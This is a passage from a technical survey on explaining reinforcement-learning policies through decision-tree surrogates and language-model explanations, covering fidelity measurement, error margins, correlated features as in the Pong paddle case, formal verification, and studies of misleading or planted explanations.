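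Across seven small tasks, Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the cases, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the small Gemma 3 1B passed 43%. Random answers passed 51%. Scores differed widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the puzzle of getting a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river and 98% on a water-measuring puzzle, but 59% on scheduling jobs of uncertain length, where random answers scored 53%. Both puzzles are famous, so having seen them in training may have helped, but they also involve less chance than the scheduling task.

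Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails such questions can't faithfully explain any policy in that environment, which seems too strong. "The car pushes left because it is not moving right" can be true even if the model that wrote it can't tell whether pushing left is wise. The results do give reason to doubt sentences that call an action safe or optimal, especially in unfamiliar tasks. If a simulator is available, computing such facts and putting them in the prompt would be safer than leaving them to the language model.

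### Better prompts, search or more training?

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting better explanations from a language model. The agents were networks trained for pole balancing and Lunar Lander. The prompt contained *feature attributions* instead of a decision path. These are numbers that estimate how much each part of the state contributed to the network's choice. The prompt also described what each action does and listed common mistakes.

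The simplest method was a single prompt that guided the model through the reasoning. The second, an adaptation of Monte Carlo tree search, had the model criticise its explanation, rewrite it and score the result. A program then chose which version to refine next and, after four rounds, returned the one with the best score. This search tree consists of draft explanations and is unrelated to any surrogate model. The third, fine-tuning, trained the model further on 500 explanations per task, which OpenAI's o1-preview had written and the researchers had checked.

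Human graders gave each explanation up to two points for soundness, meaning that it described the action's effects correctly and connected them to the agent's objective. The averages for Lunar Lander were:

| Language model | One prompt | Search | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | not tested |
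| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The two models built for step-by-step reasoning needed little help. Search helped the larger general-purpose models most, and fine-tuning helped the small ones most. Small models evaluated their own drafts poorly. When DeepSeek-R1 did the criticising and scoring instead, Llama 8B's score with search rose from 1.00 to 2.00. Combining the two methods made the results worse, with search lowering the fine-tuned Llama 8B's score from 1.90 to 1.48.

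These results come from only 15 states per task, and a model from 2024 got a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish between today's best models. The search also used almost the same scoring rules as the human graders, so it was optimising for the test. It is unknown whether its explanations would be better by another standard.

A second score, which Belouadah and colleagues call fidelity, measures whether the text names the features with the highest attributions. It is unrelated to the agreement between a tree and a network. Naming these features shows that the language model used its input, but an explanation can get full marks and still give the wrong reason if the attributions misrepresent the network. Similarly, an explanation can faithfully retell a tree's decision path and still give the wrong reason if the tree misrepresents the network.

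Model size matters in robotics too. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a causal method for explaining robots that run on behaviour trees, a structured way of programming a robot's decisions. It reports that the language models regularly gave causally incorrect reasons, and that the smaller one almost always included at least one hallucinated reason.

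Checking the text with other language models catches only some of these errors. Belouadah and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 vote on the soundness of Lunar Lander explanations. Of the 38 explanations that human experts had found unsound, the models correctly identified about two thirds but rated more than 18% as fully sound. They correctly identified only one of 12 partly sound explanations. The models often rated an explanation as fully sound if it made a few correct, well-phrased statements, even when the rest was vague.

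## How closely does the tree match the original policy?

A tree's sentences are evidence about the network only to the extent that the two models choose the same actions. Fidelity measures this as a probability, which depends on the distribution of states, D:

```
fidelity over D = probability that tree(s) = network(s), for a random state s from D
```

An engineer feeds a sample of states to the tree and the original policy, then reports the share on which they agree. The sample should exclude the states used to fit the tree, because a tree with enough leaves can memorise those. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used 100,000 recorded states to fit trees to the networks controlling simulated drones. The trees matched the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 other recorded states.

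Some networks compute a probability for each action and then choose one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers often measure the tree's fidelity against the most probable action, so even a tree with 100% fidelity can give a different action from the one the network takes.

### Which states to count

D is most often the set of states that the network visits. This suits a reader who wants to know what the network usually does, but it leaves out unusual starting positions and the consequences of the tree's own mistakes. For example, the pole-balancing tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* matched its network on recorded states, but the pole kept swinging between two angles when the tree controlled it.

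Measuring fidelity on the states the tree visits would expose disagreements in the situations its own mistakes lead to. This is more useful for predicting how well the tree will control the car, but it can miss much of the network's behaviour. A Mountain Car tree that never builds up enough speed will stay near the valley floor, where it may agree with the network in almost every state. Its fidelity would then be high, even though the sample contained no states from the final climb.

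Drawing states uniformly from the whole state space covers unusual situations, but it also includes impossible ones. In Mountain Car, for example, a car at the left wall can't already be moving right at full speed, because it would have had to come through the wall. Uniform coverage is also impractical with many features. With ten values per feature, a grid has 100 points for Mountain Car, which has two features, and 10¹⁷ for a robot with 17.

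Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) used such a grid for CartPole in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of tree depth. They acknowledged that the grid probably included many states the network rarely visited. It also left out states the network did visit, because it limited the cart's speed to 0.05, and a single push changes the speed by about 0.2.

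### A figure for each sentence

Suppose an engineer tests the three-leaf Mountain Car tree on 1,000 states that a network visited:

| Leaf | States | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-swing leaf | 600 | 590 | 98.3% |
| Right-swing leaf | 350 | 345 | 98.6% |
| Edge leaf | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Whole tree | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

One of the tree's three sentences is usually wrong, even though the tree's overall fidelity is 95%. The edge leaf's sentence, "The car pushes right because it is not moving right and is at the far left", gives the wrong action in 35 of its 50 cases (70%). The leaf covers so few states that overall fidelity would still be 93.5% if this sentence were wrong every time.

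Each sentence therefore needs its own figure, such as "true of the network in 15 of 50 recorded states". Zhang and colleagues explain an action only when the tree and the network agree on it, but the figure is still needed. Their safeguard would allow explanations for the 15 states where the network pushed right. Each would name the correct action, but a reader who took it as a general rule would usually be wrong.

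The leaf-level figures also show why overall fidelity depends on D. If agreement within each leaf stayed the same, a different distribution would only change how much each leaf counts. The shares for the tree's runs below are invented:

| Source of the states | Left-swing leaf | Right-swing leaf | Edge leaf | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's runs | 60% | 35% | 5% | 95.0% |
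| The whole state space, uniformly | 41.7% | 50% | 8.3% | 92.8% |
| The tree's runs | 50% | 30% | 20% | 84.7% |

In reality, agreement within a leaf would probably change too, because each distribution favours different parts of the leaf's region.

A single large leaf can account for most of a tree's fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a 100-leaf tree to a network that reconnects parts of a simulated power grid. They tested the tree only on states in which at least one power line was close to its limit. It chose the network's most probable action in 78.3% of these states, and they report that one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples. If the test states fall into the leaves in the same proportions, the other 99 leaves contribute at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement. Always choosing the large leaf's action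 would then match the network in at least 67.9% of the test states. The leaf's own fidelity would be between 76% and 87%.

Farooq and Iqbal's results suggest that rarely used leaves are less reliable. They report an average leaf *purity* of 94%, where purity is the share of test states in a leaf for which the network takes the leaf's action. If the average were weighted by the number of states in each leaf, it would equal the overall fidelity of 97.9%. It is lower presumably because it counts every leaf equally, which would mean that leaves with few states agree with the network less often.

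### How many states are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that is valid whatever the true fidelity is. For n independent states, the measured fidelity is within this distance of the true one with a probability of at least 95%:

```
margin = √( ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n) ) ≈ 1.36 / √n
```

The margin of error is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 states and 19 points for 50 states. The edge leaf's true fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 49%, so its sentence would be wrong more than half the time even at 49%.

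Narrowing the margin for the edge leaf to 5 points would take about 740 states from that leaf. Only one visited state in 20 belongs to it, so the engineer would need nearly 15,000 states in total. Large trees make this much harder. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 leaves each, so 20,000 test states give an average of about 11 per leaf and a margin of 41 points. When an engineer checks many leaves at 95% confidence, up to five in 100 margins could also be expected to miss the true value by chance.

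The formula assumes independent states, but states from one episode are not. The car moves by at most 0.07 per step, so consecutive states are similar, and if the tree and the network disagree in one, they will probably disagree in the next. The 50 states in the edge leaf might come from ten visits of five steps each. If the two models either agree or disagree throughout each visit, the sample contains only ten independent observations, and the margin grows to 43 points. The edge leaf's sentence could then be true in most cases.

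One remedy is to compute fidelity for each episode and treat episodes, rather than states, as the sample. The engineer should also test the tree on whole episodes kept out of the training data. Otherwise, a test state may be almost identical to one the tree was fitted to.

### Agreement, return and the cost of a mistake

A tree that often disagrees with the original policy can still earn a higher return, as Qian and Zhao's RoadRunner tree did. The power-grid tree also earned 23.3% more reward than its network, and it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. A random forest, in which 100 trees vote on the action, matched the network's actions less often than the single tree did (63.3% against 78.3%) but earned almost exactly the same reward as the tree.

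Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network's training was incomplete and that it sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. Their tree also had some risky moments that its high return doesn't show. In one episode, it survived the full three weeks but briefly loaded a power line to more than 120% of its limit.

A third measure is the value lost per mistake. If the tree disagrees with the network in state s, the loss is V(s) minus Q(s,a), where a is the tree's action and both values assume that the network takes over afterwards. VIPER's weight uses the worst possible action instead. With exact values, the three measures are connected:

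```
lost return = disagreements per episode × average value lost per disagreement
```

Both factors refer to the tree's own episodes, because the difference in expected return between the network and the tree can be calculated by handing decisions over to the tree one at a time. To begin with, the tree makes only the first decision in an episode and the network makes the rest. Then the tree makes the first two, and so on. Each additional decision lowers the expected return by the value lost in the state where the tree makes it, and these losses add up to the whole difference.

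Here are four invented Mountain Car trees, fitted to a network that needs 100 steps to reach the flag:

| Tree | Disagreements per episode | Agreement | Steps lost per disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many harmless mistakes | 40 | 62% | 0.1 | -104 |
| One costly mistake | 1 | 99.4% | 80 | -180 |
| Many improvements | 20 | 78% | -0.5 | -90 |
| A rare, costly mistake | 0.01 | 99.99% | 80 | -100.8 |

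One tree matches the network almost perfectly but controls the car badly because of a single serious mistake. The tree with many improvements over the network controls the car best, but it chooses a different action from the network in 22% of the states it visits.

The tree with the rare mistake scores very well on both agreement and return, because the mistake happens only once in 100 episodes. A random sample of 1,000 states would have about a 10% chance of including it. Averages give such rare states almost no weight, but if the mistake caused a collision instead of a delay, an engineer would need the explanation to be correct in this state more than in any other.

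*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that could help find such states. A state's *agency* is the difference between the best and worst results still achievable from it. Its *cost of error* is the loss from choosing the worst action there once and acting well afterwards. The paper uses them to decide which states matter most when fitting a tree, but an engineer could also use them to report fidelity separately for the most critical states.

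This separate figure matters because a type of state can account for few of the disagreements and still have a high error rate. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of disagreements occurred when a drone was within a distance of two from another drone, and they use this to explain why the trees and networks had such similar safety results. Since the trees and networks disagreed in 2.1% of states, these close-range disagreements make up about 0.15% of all states. If drones are that close together in only 1% of states, the tree would misreport the network's action in about 15% of those states, seven times the average rate.

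### Proving an exact match

An engineer doesn't need a sample if a program can prove that two models agree everywhere. This is easy for two ordinary decision trees. Each leaf covers a rectangular region of states, so the program takes every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and checks whether their regions overlap and their actions differ. Comparing a three-leaf tree with a 340-leaf tree takes 1,020 such checks.

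Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, contrast this with comparing a tree to an ensemble of voting trees. That problem and verifying neural networks are both NP-hard, so nobody knows a method for either that is fast in every case. To prove that a tree matches a network, a program would have to show for every leaf that the network chooses the leaf's action throughout the leaf's region. This may still be feasible for small networks, and a failed proof can be useful if it produces a state where the two models disagree.

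Vidal and Ferry also describe a compromise that requires an exact match only in plausible regions, such as those that contain data. For Mountain Car, this could exclude the state in which the car has come through the wall. It could also exclude rare but possible states, so the choice of region matters, as the choice of D does for fidelity.

If a system has a finite number of states, a program can also search for a tree that matches the policy exactly. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) turns the search into a set of logical constraints. Whenever a state reaches a leaf, the leaf's action must be the policy's action in that state. A solver then looks for features, thresholds and leaf actions that satisfy all the constraints for a tree of a given shape. If none exist, no tree of that shape can match the policy. This approach is slow, and in Kinská and colleagues'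 comparison, the tool based on it solved only 15 of 38 test problems.

### Exact trees and trees with a permitted loss

dtControl 2, an established tool for turning controllers into trees, represents a controller exactly. The resulting trees can be enormous. For a protocol in which several processes compete for a shared resource, the tree had 171,373 nodes. Its successor, dtControl 2+ε, lets the user choose a permitted loss, ε, and builds a smaller tree:

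1. A model checker computes the best achievable result and a controller that achieves it.
2. The tool removes states where the choice of action doesn't matter, or where it can change the result by less than ε.
3. It fits a tree to the remaining states and tries to prune it.
4. The model checker computes the tree's result. If the loss is greater than ε, the tool tries again with fewer shortcuts.

Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a hillside without hitting obstacles and has a 10% chance of sliding south at each move. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant decisions reduces it to 21 without any loss. If the robot's chance of success may fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough, and one sentence can describe the whole tree: "Go up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down."

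With a permitted loss of 0.01, the tool found trees with at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 test problems. For 18 of them, the tree was a single node, which means the controller can take one particular action wherever it is available and choose at random elsewhere.

This guarantee covers how well the tree performs, but not how often it agrees with the original controller, which may use many other actions. A single-node tree can therefore justify the statement "Always choosing this action loses at most 0.01", but "The controller always chooses this action" could still be wrong in most states.

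The controllers in these tests came from a model checker, which needs a complete description of the system. Many trained networks, however, control systems that have no such description.

### Proving properties of the tree

Engineers also use surrogates to check safety, because proving that a tree avoids collisions is much easier than proving it for a network. Farooq and Iqbal did this for five drones that search a grid for three targets. They translated the trees into a probabilistic model and used a model checker to test 18 properties. The model satisfied 16 of them, including the collision requirement, with a collision probability of 0.3% per episode against a limit of 1%.

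This result doesn't automatically apply to the networks. If a tree and its network start in the same state, they behave identically until they first disagree. With a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the chance of any disagreement within 200 steps is at most 200 × 0.021, or 4.2. The resulting upper bound on the network's collision probability is 0.003 + 4.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Guaranteeing a collision probability below 1% this way would require fidelity above 99.996%.

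Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and ran the networks for 10,000 simulated episodes to compare the results directly:

| Event | Tree-based model | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe separation throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The tree's safety results are close to those of the networks, which did slightly better on every measure. The simulations are statistical evidence, not proof, that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide. Both the simulations and the model assume that the drones start at random positions. If the drones started close together, the collision probability could be quite different.

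The model also assumes that the network's disagreements with the tree occur at random within each leaf. It takes the tree's action with a probability equal to the leaf's purity and otherwise picks another action at random. But a network might disagree with the tree every time in one small part of the leaf's region and never elsewhere. The model would treat this as an occasional error anywhere in the leaf, and could underestimate the risk if that small part is where drones come close to each other.

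Checking the tree can also make the network look worse than it is, because the tree may have flaws that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree had one such flaw.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) distinguishes three claims: agreement on samples, exact equivalence of a controller extracted from a network, and transfer of that equivalence to the network itself. The equivalence proofs, which GPT-6 Astra generated and the researchers checked, hold for inputs of any length. Applying them to the trained network requires further assumptions about its stability, which finite experiments alone can't establish.

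## Can a tree that matches the policy's actions give the wrong reasons?

A tree can give the wrong reasons even if it chooses the same action as the network in every recorded state. Two features of a task often change together. A tree that tests one of them then predicts the network's actions as well as a tree that tests the other, and the recorded states don't show which feature the network uses.

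Suppose Mountain Car had a dashboard lamp that is on whenever the car is moving right, and the network received the lamp's state as a third input. Away from the left edge, the network pushes right when the car is moving right and left otherwise. Two single-test trees match this behaviour perfectly. The *velocity tree* tests whether the velocity is above 0 and gives the explanation "The car pushes right because it is moving right." The *lamp tree* tests whether the lamp is on and gives the explanation "The car pushes right because the lamp is on."

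CART scores the two tests equally, so something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns in the data file, determines which reason the reader gets. More data won't break the tie, and neither will DAgger, because the lamp also follows the velocity when the tree is in control.

To find out which feature the network uses, an engineer has to separate them by setting the lamp by hand while leaving the velocity alone. Here are four networks that nobody could tell apart from the log:

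| Car's direction | Lamp | In the log? | Uses velocity | Uses lamp | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | on | yes | right | right | right | right |
| left | off | yes | left | left | left | left |
| left | on | no | left | right | left | right |
| right | off | no | right | left | left | right |

Both of the last two rows are needed to identify the network. If the car rolls left with the lamp on and the network still pushes left, the network might use only the velocity or might need both signals. For a network that uses only the velocity, the lamp tree has a fidelity of 100% on the logged states and 0% on the separated ones.

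The separated states never occurred in training, so the network's action in any one of them could be an accident, as in the strange patches that Engelhardt and colleagues found in their Mountain Car network. The engineer should therefore repeat the test at many positions and speeds.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A real example comes from Pong, where the agent has to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that list the objects in each frame, compute relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and use those relations to choose an action. They trained a small network to make the choice, then replaced it with a tree fitted by VIPER. In the Pong state they examined, the tree's decision path compared the vertical positions of the two paddles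 and made little use of the ball.

This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle while a random agent played, and found a correlation of 0.996. They suggest that the paddle may even be the more reliable signal, since the ball flickers on the screen.

They then separated the two features. In one modified game the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in the other it stops moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, the tree-based agents and ordinary image-based networks both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this weakness. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays for sensible reasons.

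The tree was therefore more informative than the maps, but it still provided only a good guess about the agent's reasons. With a correlation of 0.996, a tree that tested the ball's height could probably have matched the actions almost as well. Delfosse and colleagues repaired the agent by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent could play both the ordinary game and the one with the invisible opponent.

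Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, later trained Pong agents on six kinds of input. All six reached the perfect score of 21 in the ordinary game:

| Input | Ordinary game | Opponent stops moving | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale frames | 21 | -4.4 | not reported |
| Frames with the background removed | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
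| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | -21 | -20.9 |

Agents with identical scores evidently relied on different things. An engineer who fitted trees to their ordinary games would find much the same correlation in all six logs. The engineer could easily write "the paddle moves up because the ball is above it" about an agent that actually follows the opponent.

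The list of object properties is the easiest input to put into words, and the agent that used it did worst. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) likewise notes that describing a scene as objects doesn't break the link between ball and paddle. Blüml and colleagues conclude that masking the image was enough for the repair, so a symbolic description of the game isn't required. However, their result for the white boxes with a motionless opponent is uncertain, with an interval from -2 to 20, and masking gave much less protection when they changed the rules of other games.

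An agent may score lower on a modified game because the game is harder, so a lower score alone doesn't prove that the agent had the wrong reasons. To check for this, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) also tested people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. People did better on the modified version in 13 of 15 games, including Pong with the opponent that stops moving. Five of six deep agents scored much lower in that version of Pong, with DQN falling from 19 to -15 and PPO from 18 to -15. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, which could be due to chance.

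This rules out difficulty as the explanation, but a network could still fail because the game looks unfamiliar. A more direct test would be to move only the opponent's paddle in a frozen frame and record whether the network's action changes.

### Rival trees from nearly the same data

Features are seldom as closely correlated as the lamp and the velocity. Suppose the lamp reacts one step late, so the two sometimes differ. An engineer logs ten episodes of 100 states each. The velocity test fails to match the network's action in 12 of the 1,000 states and the lamp test in 13, so CART will normally split on the velocity.

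Now the engineer leaves out one episode, in which the lamp test made two errors and the velocity test made none. The lamp test then has 11 errors to the velocity test's 12, so the new tree uses the lamp. Each tree has a fidelity of 98.8% on its own data, but the explanation has changed from the car's motion to a light on the dashboard. In a deeper tree, a different first test also changes the groups below it, so all the later tests may change too.

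The velocity tree and the lamp tree give opposite actions as soon as the lamp fails. This makes the problem different from redundant tests, where rearranging the tree changes no action.

An engineer can look for competing explanations by refitting the tree many times, each time on a random selection of whole episodes. If 55 of 100 trees test the velocity and 45 test the lamp, the explanation should mention both: "The car pushes right when it is moving right, and the lamp is nearly always on at those times. The recorded states don't show whether the network responds to the velocity or the lamp."

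The refitted trees can all agree and still give the wrong reason. If the velocity and the lamp tie exactly and the column order is fixed, all 100 trees would test the velocity even if the network used only the lamp. A useful check is to remove the chosen feature and fit the tree again. If fidelity hardly drops, something else in the data can replace that feature, and the explanation should name it. A large drop is better evidence that the network uses the chosen feature, but the check only covers features in the data. A network that receives images may respond to something that isn't among them.

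### Surrogates built to mislead

Someone could deliberately pick the rival explanation that makes a policy look best. Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019) tested whether this would work on people, using a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or reoffend. The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and most wanted it to leave out race and gender.

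Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They wrote it as a list of readable rules so that they could also show people the model itself. Finally they fitted three surrogates to it, controlling which features each could mention. Of the students, 41 went on to see either the model's rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

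| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three surrogates were almost equally accurate, but trust ranged from 10% to 88% depending on which features the surrogate mentioned. All participants had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Only about ten people saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large.

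The trick works because other features in the data carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the extreme case, in which two features are always equal. If the model tests whether the second feature is at least 0 and the surrogate applies the same test to the first, the surrogate has perfect fidelity but gives the wrong reason, as in the lamp example.

Their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary fitting produces such a surrogate, because they forced the choice of features. With control policies, such a surrogate could arise without bad intent. A researcher who considered the opponent's paddle irrelevant to Pong might leave it out of the tree's inputs. The tree's explanations would then refer only to the ball, and its fidelity would probably still be high.

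### Faithful enough for what?

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues against using surrogates to explain black boxes. A surrogate can predict a black box's outputs almost perfectly while using different features, so it may not describe how the black box works. For decisions with serious consequences, Rudin wants models that people can read without a surrogate.

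Zhang and colleagues also concede that no explanation fitted after the fact is guaranteed to represent a policy's actual decision process, but they draw a milder conclusion than Rudin, whom they don't mention. They think an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, and how faithful that is depends on its purpose and audience. People use rough mental models to explain how pets and other people behave, and can still plan around that behaviour.

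The lamp example supports this for some readers. Anyone who wants to predict the pushes in an ordinary episode can use either sentence, but a mechanic about to disconnect the lamp needs the right one. "The paddle follows the ball" may be good enough for someone watching an ordinary game of Pong, but it would badly mislead a developer who wants to play the agent against a different opponent.

The bail example counts more clearly against Zhang and colleagues. The students cared about the model's actual reasons, because they find a model that uses race unacceptable however well a fairer-looking surrogate predicts its output. The third surrogate would not be faithful enough for that purpose even if it matched the model on every output.

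Their standard is therefore reasonable where the features will stay correlated and the reader only needs to predict actions. But readers often can't know whether the correlation will last. Pong had been a standard test for years before Delfosse and colleagues reported that agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

The Pong example also complicates Rudin's position a little. The agent was itself a readable tree, yet it relied on the wrong paddle. Its readability didn't prevent the fault, but it did help the researchers find it. A surrogate could help in the same way, by listing possible faults to test for in the network.

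### Planting the reasons

Zhang and colleagues could score explanations of their rescue agents because they had written the agents' rules themselves. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) applied this idea on a much larger scale by training known rules into a neural network. They generated random decision trees that test one to four of ten named fields, such as the price or colour of a car, and trained 720 copies of a small language model to give the trees' yes-or-no answers. One group of models also learned to explain its answers by the true rule, another learned to explain them by a false rule about other fields, and the third learned no explanations.

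An investigating program saw ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with additional information. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to other inputs. Zhong and colleagues scored both the predictions and the fields named in the rule. The field score, called F1, is 100% if the rule names exactly the right fields, and it drops for missing or extra ones. If the true rule uses three fields and the proposed one names four, two of them correct, the score is 57%. These are the average field scores:

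| Information available | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 61.6% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| Examples and the model's explanations | 65.7% | 80.5% | 56.2% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 78.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Vote among trees that fit the examples | 68.0% | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Relevance patching traces an answer back through the network and estimates how much each field contributed. It gave the best results whenever the model's own explanations were missing or false. Most other tools for looking inside the network added little, apart from simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to a slight change in each input. The usefulness of gradients makes sense if a gradient is seen as a tiny intervention that changes one input and leaves the others fixed.

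The scores also show that correct predictions are a poor measure of correct reasons. For the deepest rules, in models without explanations, relevance patching raised prediction accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, but raised the field score from 34.0% to 56.7%.

The vote among trees is the closest thing here to a surrogate. It relied on the correct assumption that the hidden rule was a tree, but it still often identified the wrong fields because many trees fit ten examples. Engineers usually have far more data from a control policy, which would reduce this problem, but correlated features would remain a problem with any amount of data.

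The engineer could adapt the method to Mountain Car by training one network to follow the velocity and another to follow the lamp. The training data would have to include states in which the velocity and the lamp call for different actions, or either network could learn either feature. The engineer would then fit a tree to each network using only ordinary episodes, in which the two networks act identically. An explanation method that gives both networks the same explanation must be wrong about at least one.

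Such a test would still be easier than explaining a policy that learned from rewards. Zhong and colleagues planted short rules over labelled fields. In their test, no answer affected the next input, whereas a control policy's actions determine which states come next. Success on planted rules would therefore be weak evidence about real policies, though failure would be a serious warning.

### Reasons as causes

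Foutter and colleagues formally define what these tests look for, using driving policies that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then plan a path. The text is mechanistically faithful if each step affects the path only through the steps after it. The definition uses the *do* operator from the theory of causation, where do(x = 1) means forcing x to be 1 rather than observing cases where it already is. If someone forces a new justification, the planned paths must follow the distribution that the later steps would produce from it, and the camera image must not be able to restore the old plan by another route.

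Only the idea of forcing a value carries over to surrogates, where the engineer forces a feature of the state instead of a step in the text:

```
policy(velocity = −0.02, do(lamp = on))  compared with
policy(velocity = −0.02, do(lamp = off))
```

If the actions differ, the lamp is a cause of the action at that velocity. If they are the same, the lamp might still matter elsewhere. For example, if the network pushes right when the car is moving right or the lamp is on, and both are true, changing either one alone doesn't change the action. Testing one feature at a time would then find no reason for the action, so features that might replace each other have to be changed together as well as separately.

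When a policy takes images as input, the experimenter has to edit the picture. Foutter and colleagues used an image model to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. They then checked whether the policy's text and path both changed in response, and whether the text gave the hazard as the reason. Their best policy passed in 7.6% of scenes and an existing driving model in 4.6%, a difference of about two scenes. They treat the results as a rough indication because none of the policies had trained on generated images. The same technique could move the ball in a Pong frame, but there too the network might react to the picture looking odd.

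Some features can't be separated in the environment. In Mountain Car, the shape of the hill fixes the car's height at each position. If a network receives both numbers, an engineer can still feed it a height that doesn't match the position and see which one its actions depend on. The result wouldn't matter in a normal episode, but the engineer could use it to predict what the network does when the height sensor breaks.

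## How can the finished explanation be tested?

Measuring a tree's fidelity doesn't test the words. Suppose a tree chooses the policy's action in 95 of 100 states, and the text reports the tree's action correctly in 90 of the same 100. The text is then right about the policy in at least 85. In the worst case, the tree's five errors and the text's ten errors fall in 15 different states:

```
share of states where the text is right ≥ 1 − (1 − 0.95) − (1 − 0.90) = 0.85
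```

The true share may be higher because both errors can occur in the same state. If the tree's five errors all fall among the text's ten, 90 states have neither error. Two errors can also cancel out. For example, if the policy pushes right, the tree wrongly pushes left, and the text wrongly gives the tree's action as a push to the right, the text matches the policy by accident. If this happens in all five states, the text is right in 95.

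Multiplying 0.95 by 0.90 gives 85.5%, but that figure assumes the two kinds of error are unrelated and ignores cases where one cancels the other. The errors probably are related, since both the tree's tests and phrases like "far left" tend to fail near a threshold.

The bound holds only if both percentages come from the same states. A text could be wrong about the tree in only 10% of the whole state space, but that 10% could include most of the states the car visits. The bound also covers only the actions, not the reasons for them. A text that wrongly gives the dashboard lamp as the reason for every action could still name the right action in all 100 states.

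### Turning the text back into rules

An engineer can do without the bound by comparing the text directly with the policy. Terra and colleagues do this by converting their explanations back into rules that a computer can run. Their system answers questions such as "When will you push right?" A language model translates the question into a database query, and a fixed procedure writes the answer:

1. For each feature separately, fit a small tree that predicts the action from that feature alone. Its thresholds divide the feature into levels such as "low", "medium" and "high".
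2. Replace the numbers in each logged state with levels.
3. Take the states in which the policy chose the action in question and sort them into clusters.
4. In each cluster, keep the most common combinations of levels until they cover a set share of its states, usually 70%. Describe the cluster by the features on which these combinations agree.
5. Join the features with "and" and the clusters with "or", using a template.

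Learning the thresholds from the actions helps. When Terra and colleagues split each feature at its median instead, the match with the Mountain Car policy fell from 81.8% to 68.3% of logged states. A median often separates similar states, giving them different names for no good reason.

Each condition in the text then becomes a rule for the action it describes, weighted by the share of matching states in which the policy took that action. Suppose the car is slow and near the middle in 100 logged states, and the policy pushes left in 70 of them and right in 30. If this condition appears in the descriptions of both actions, it counts 0.7 towards "push left" and 0.3 towards "push right". The program adds up the weights of the matching rules for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If a state meets none of the conditions, the program uses the closest one.

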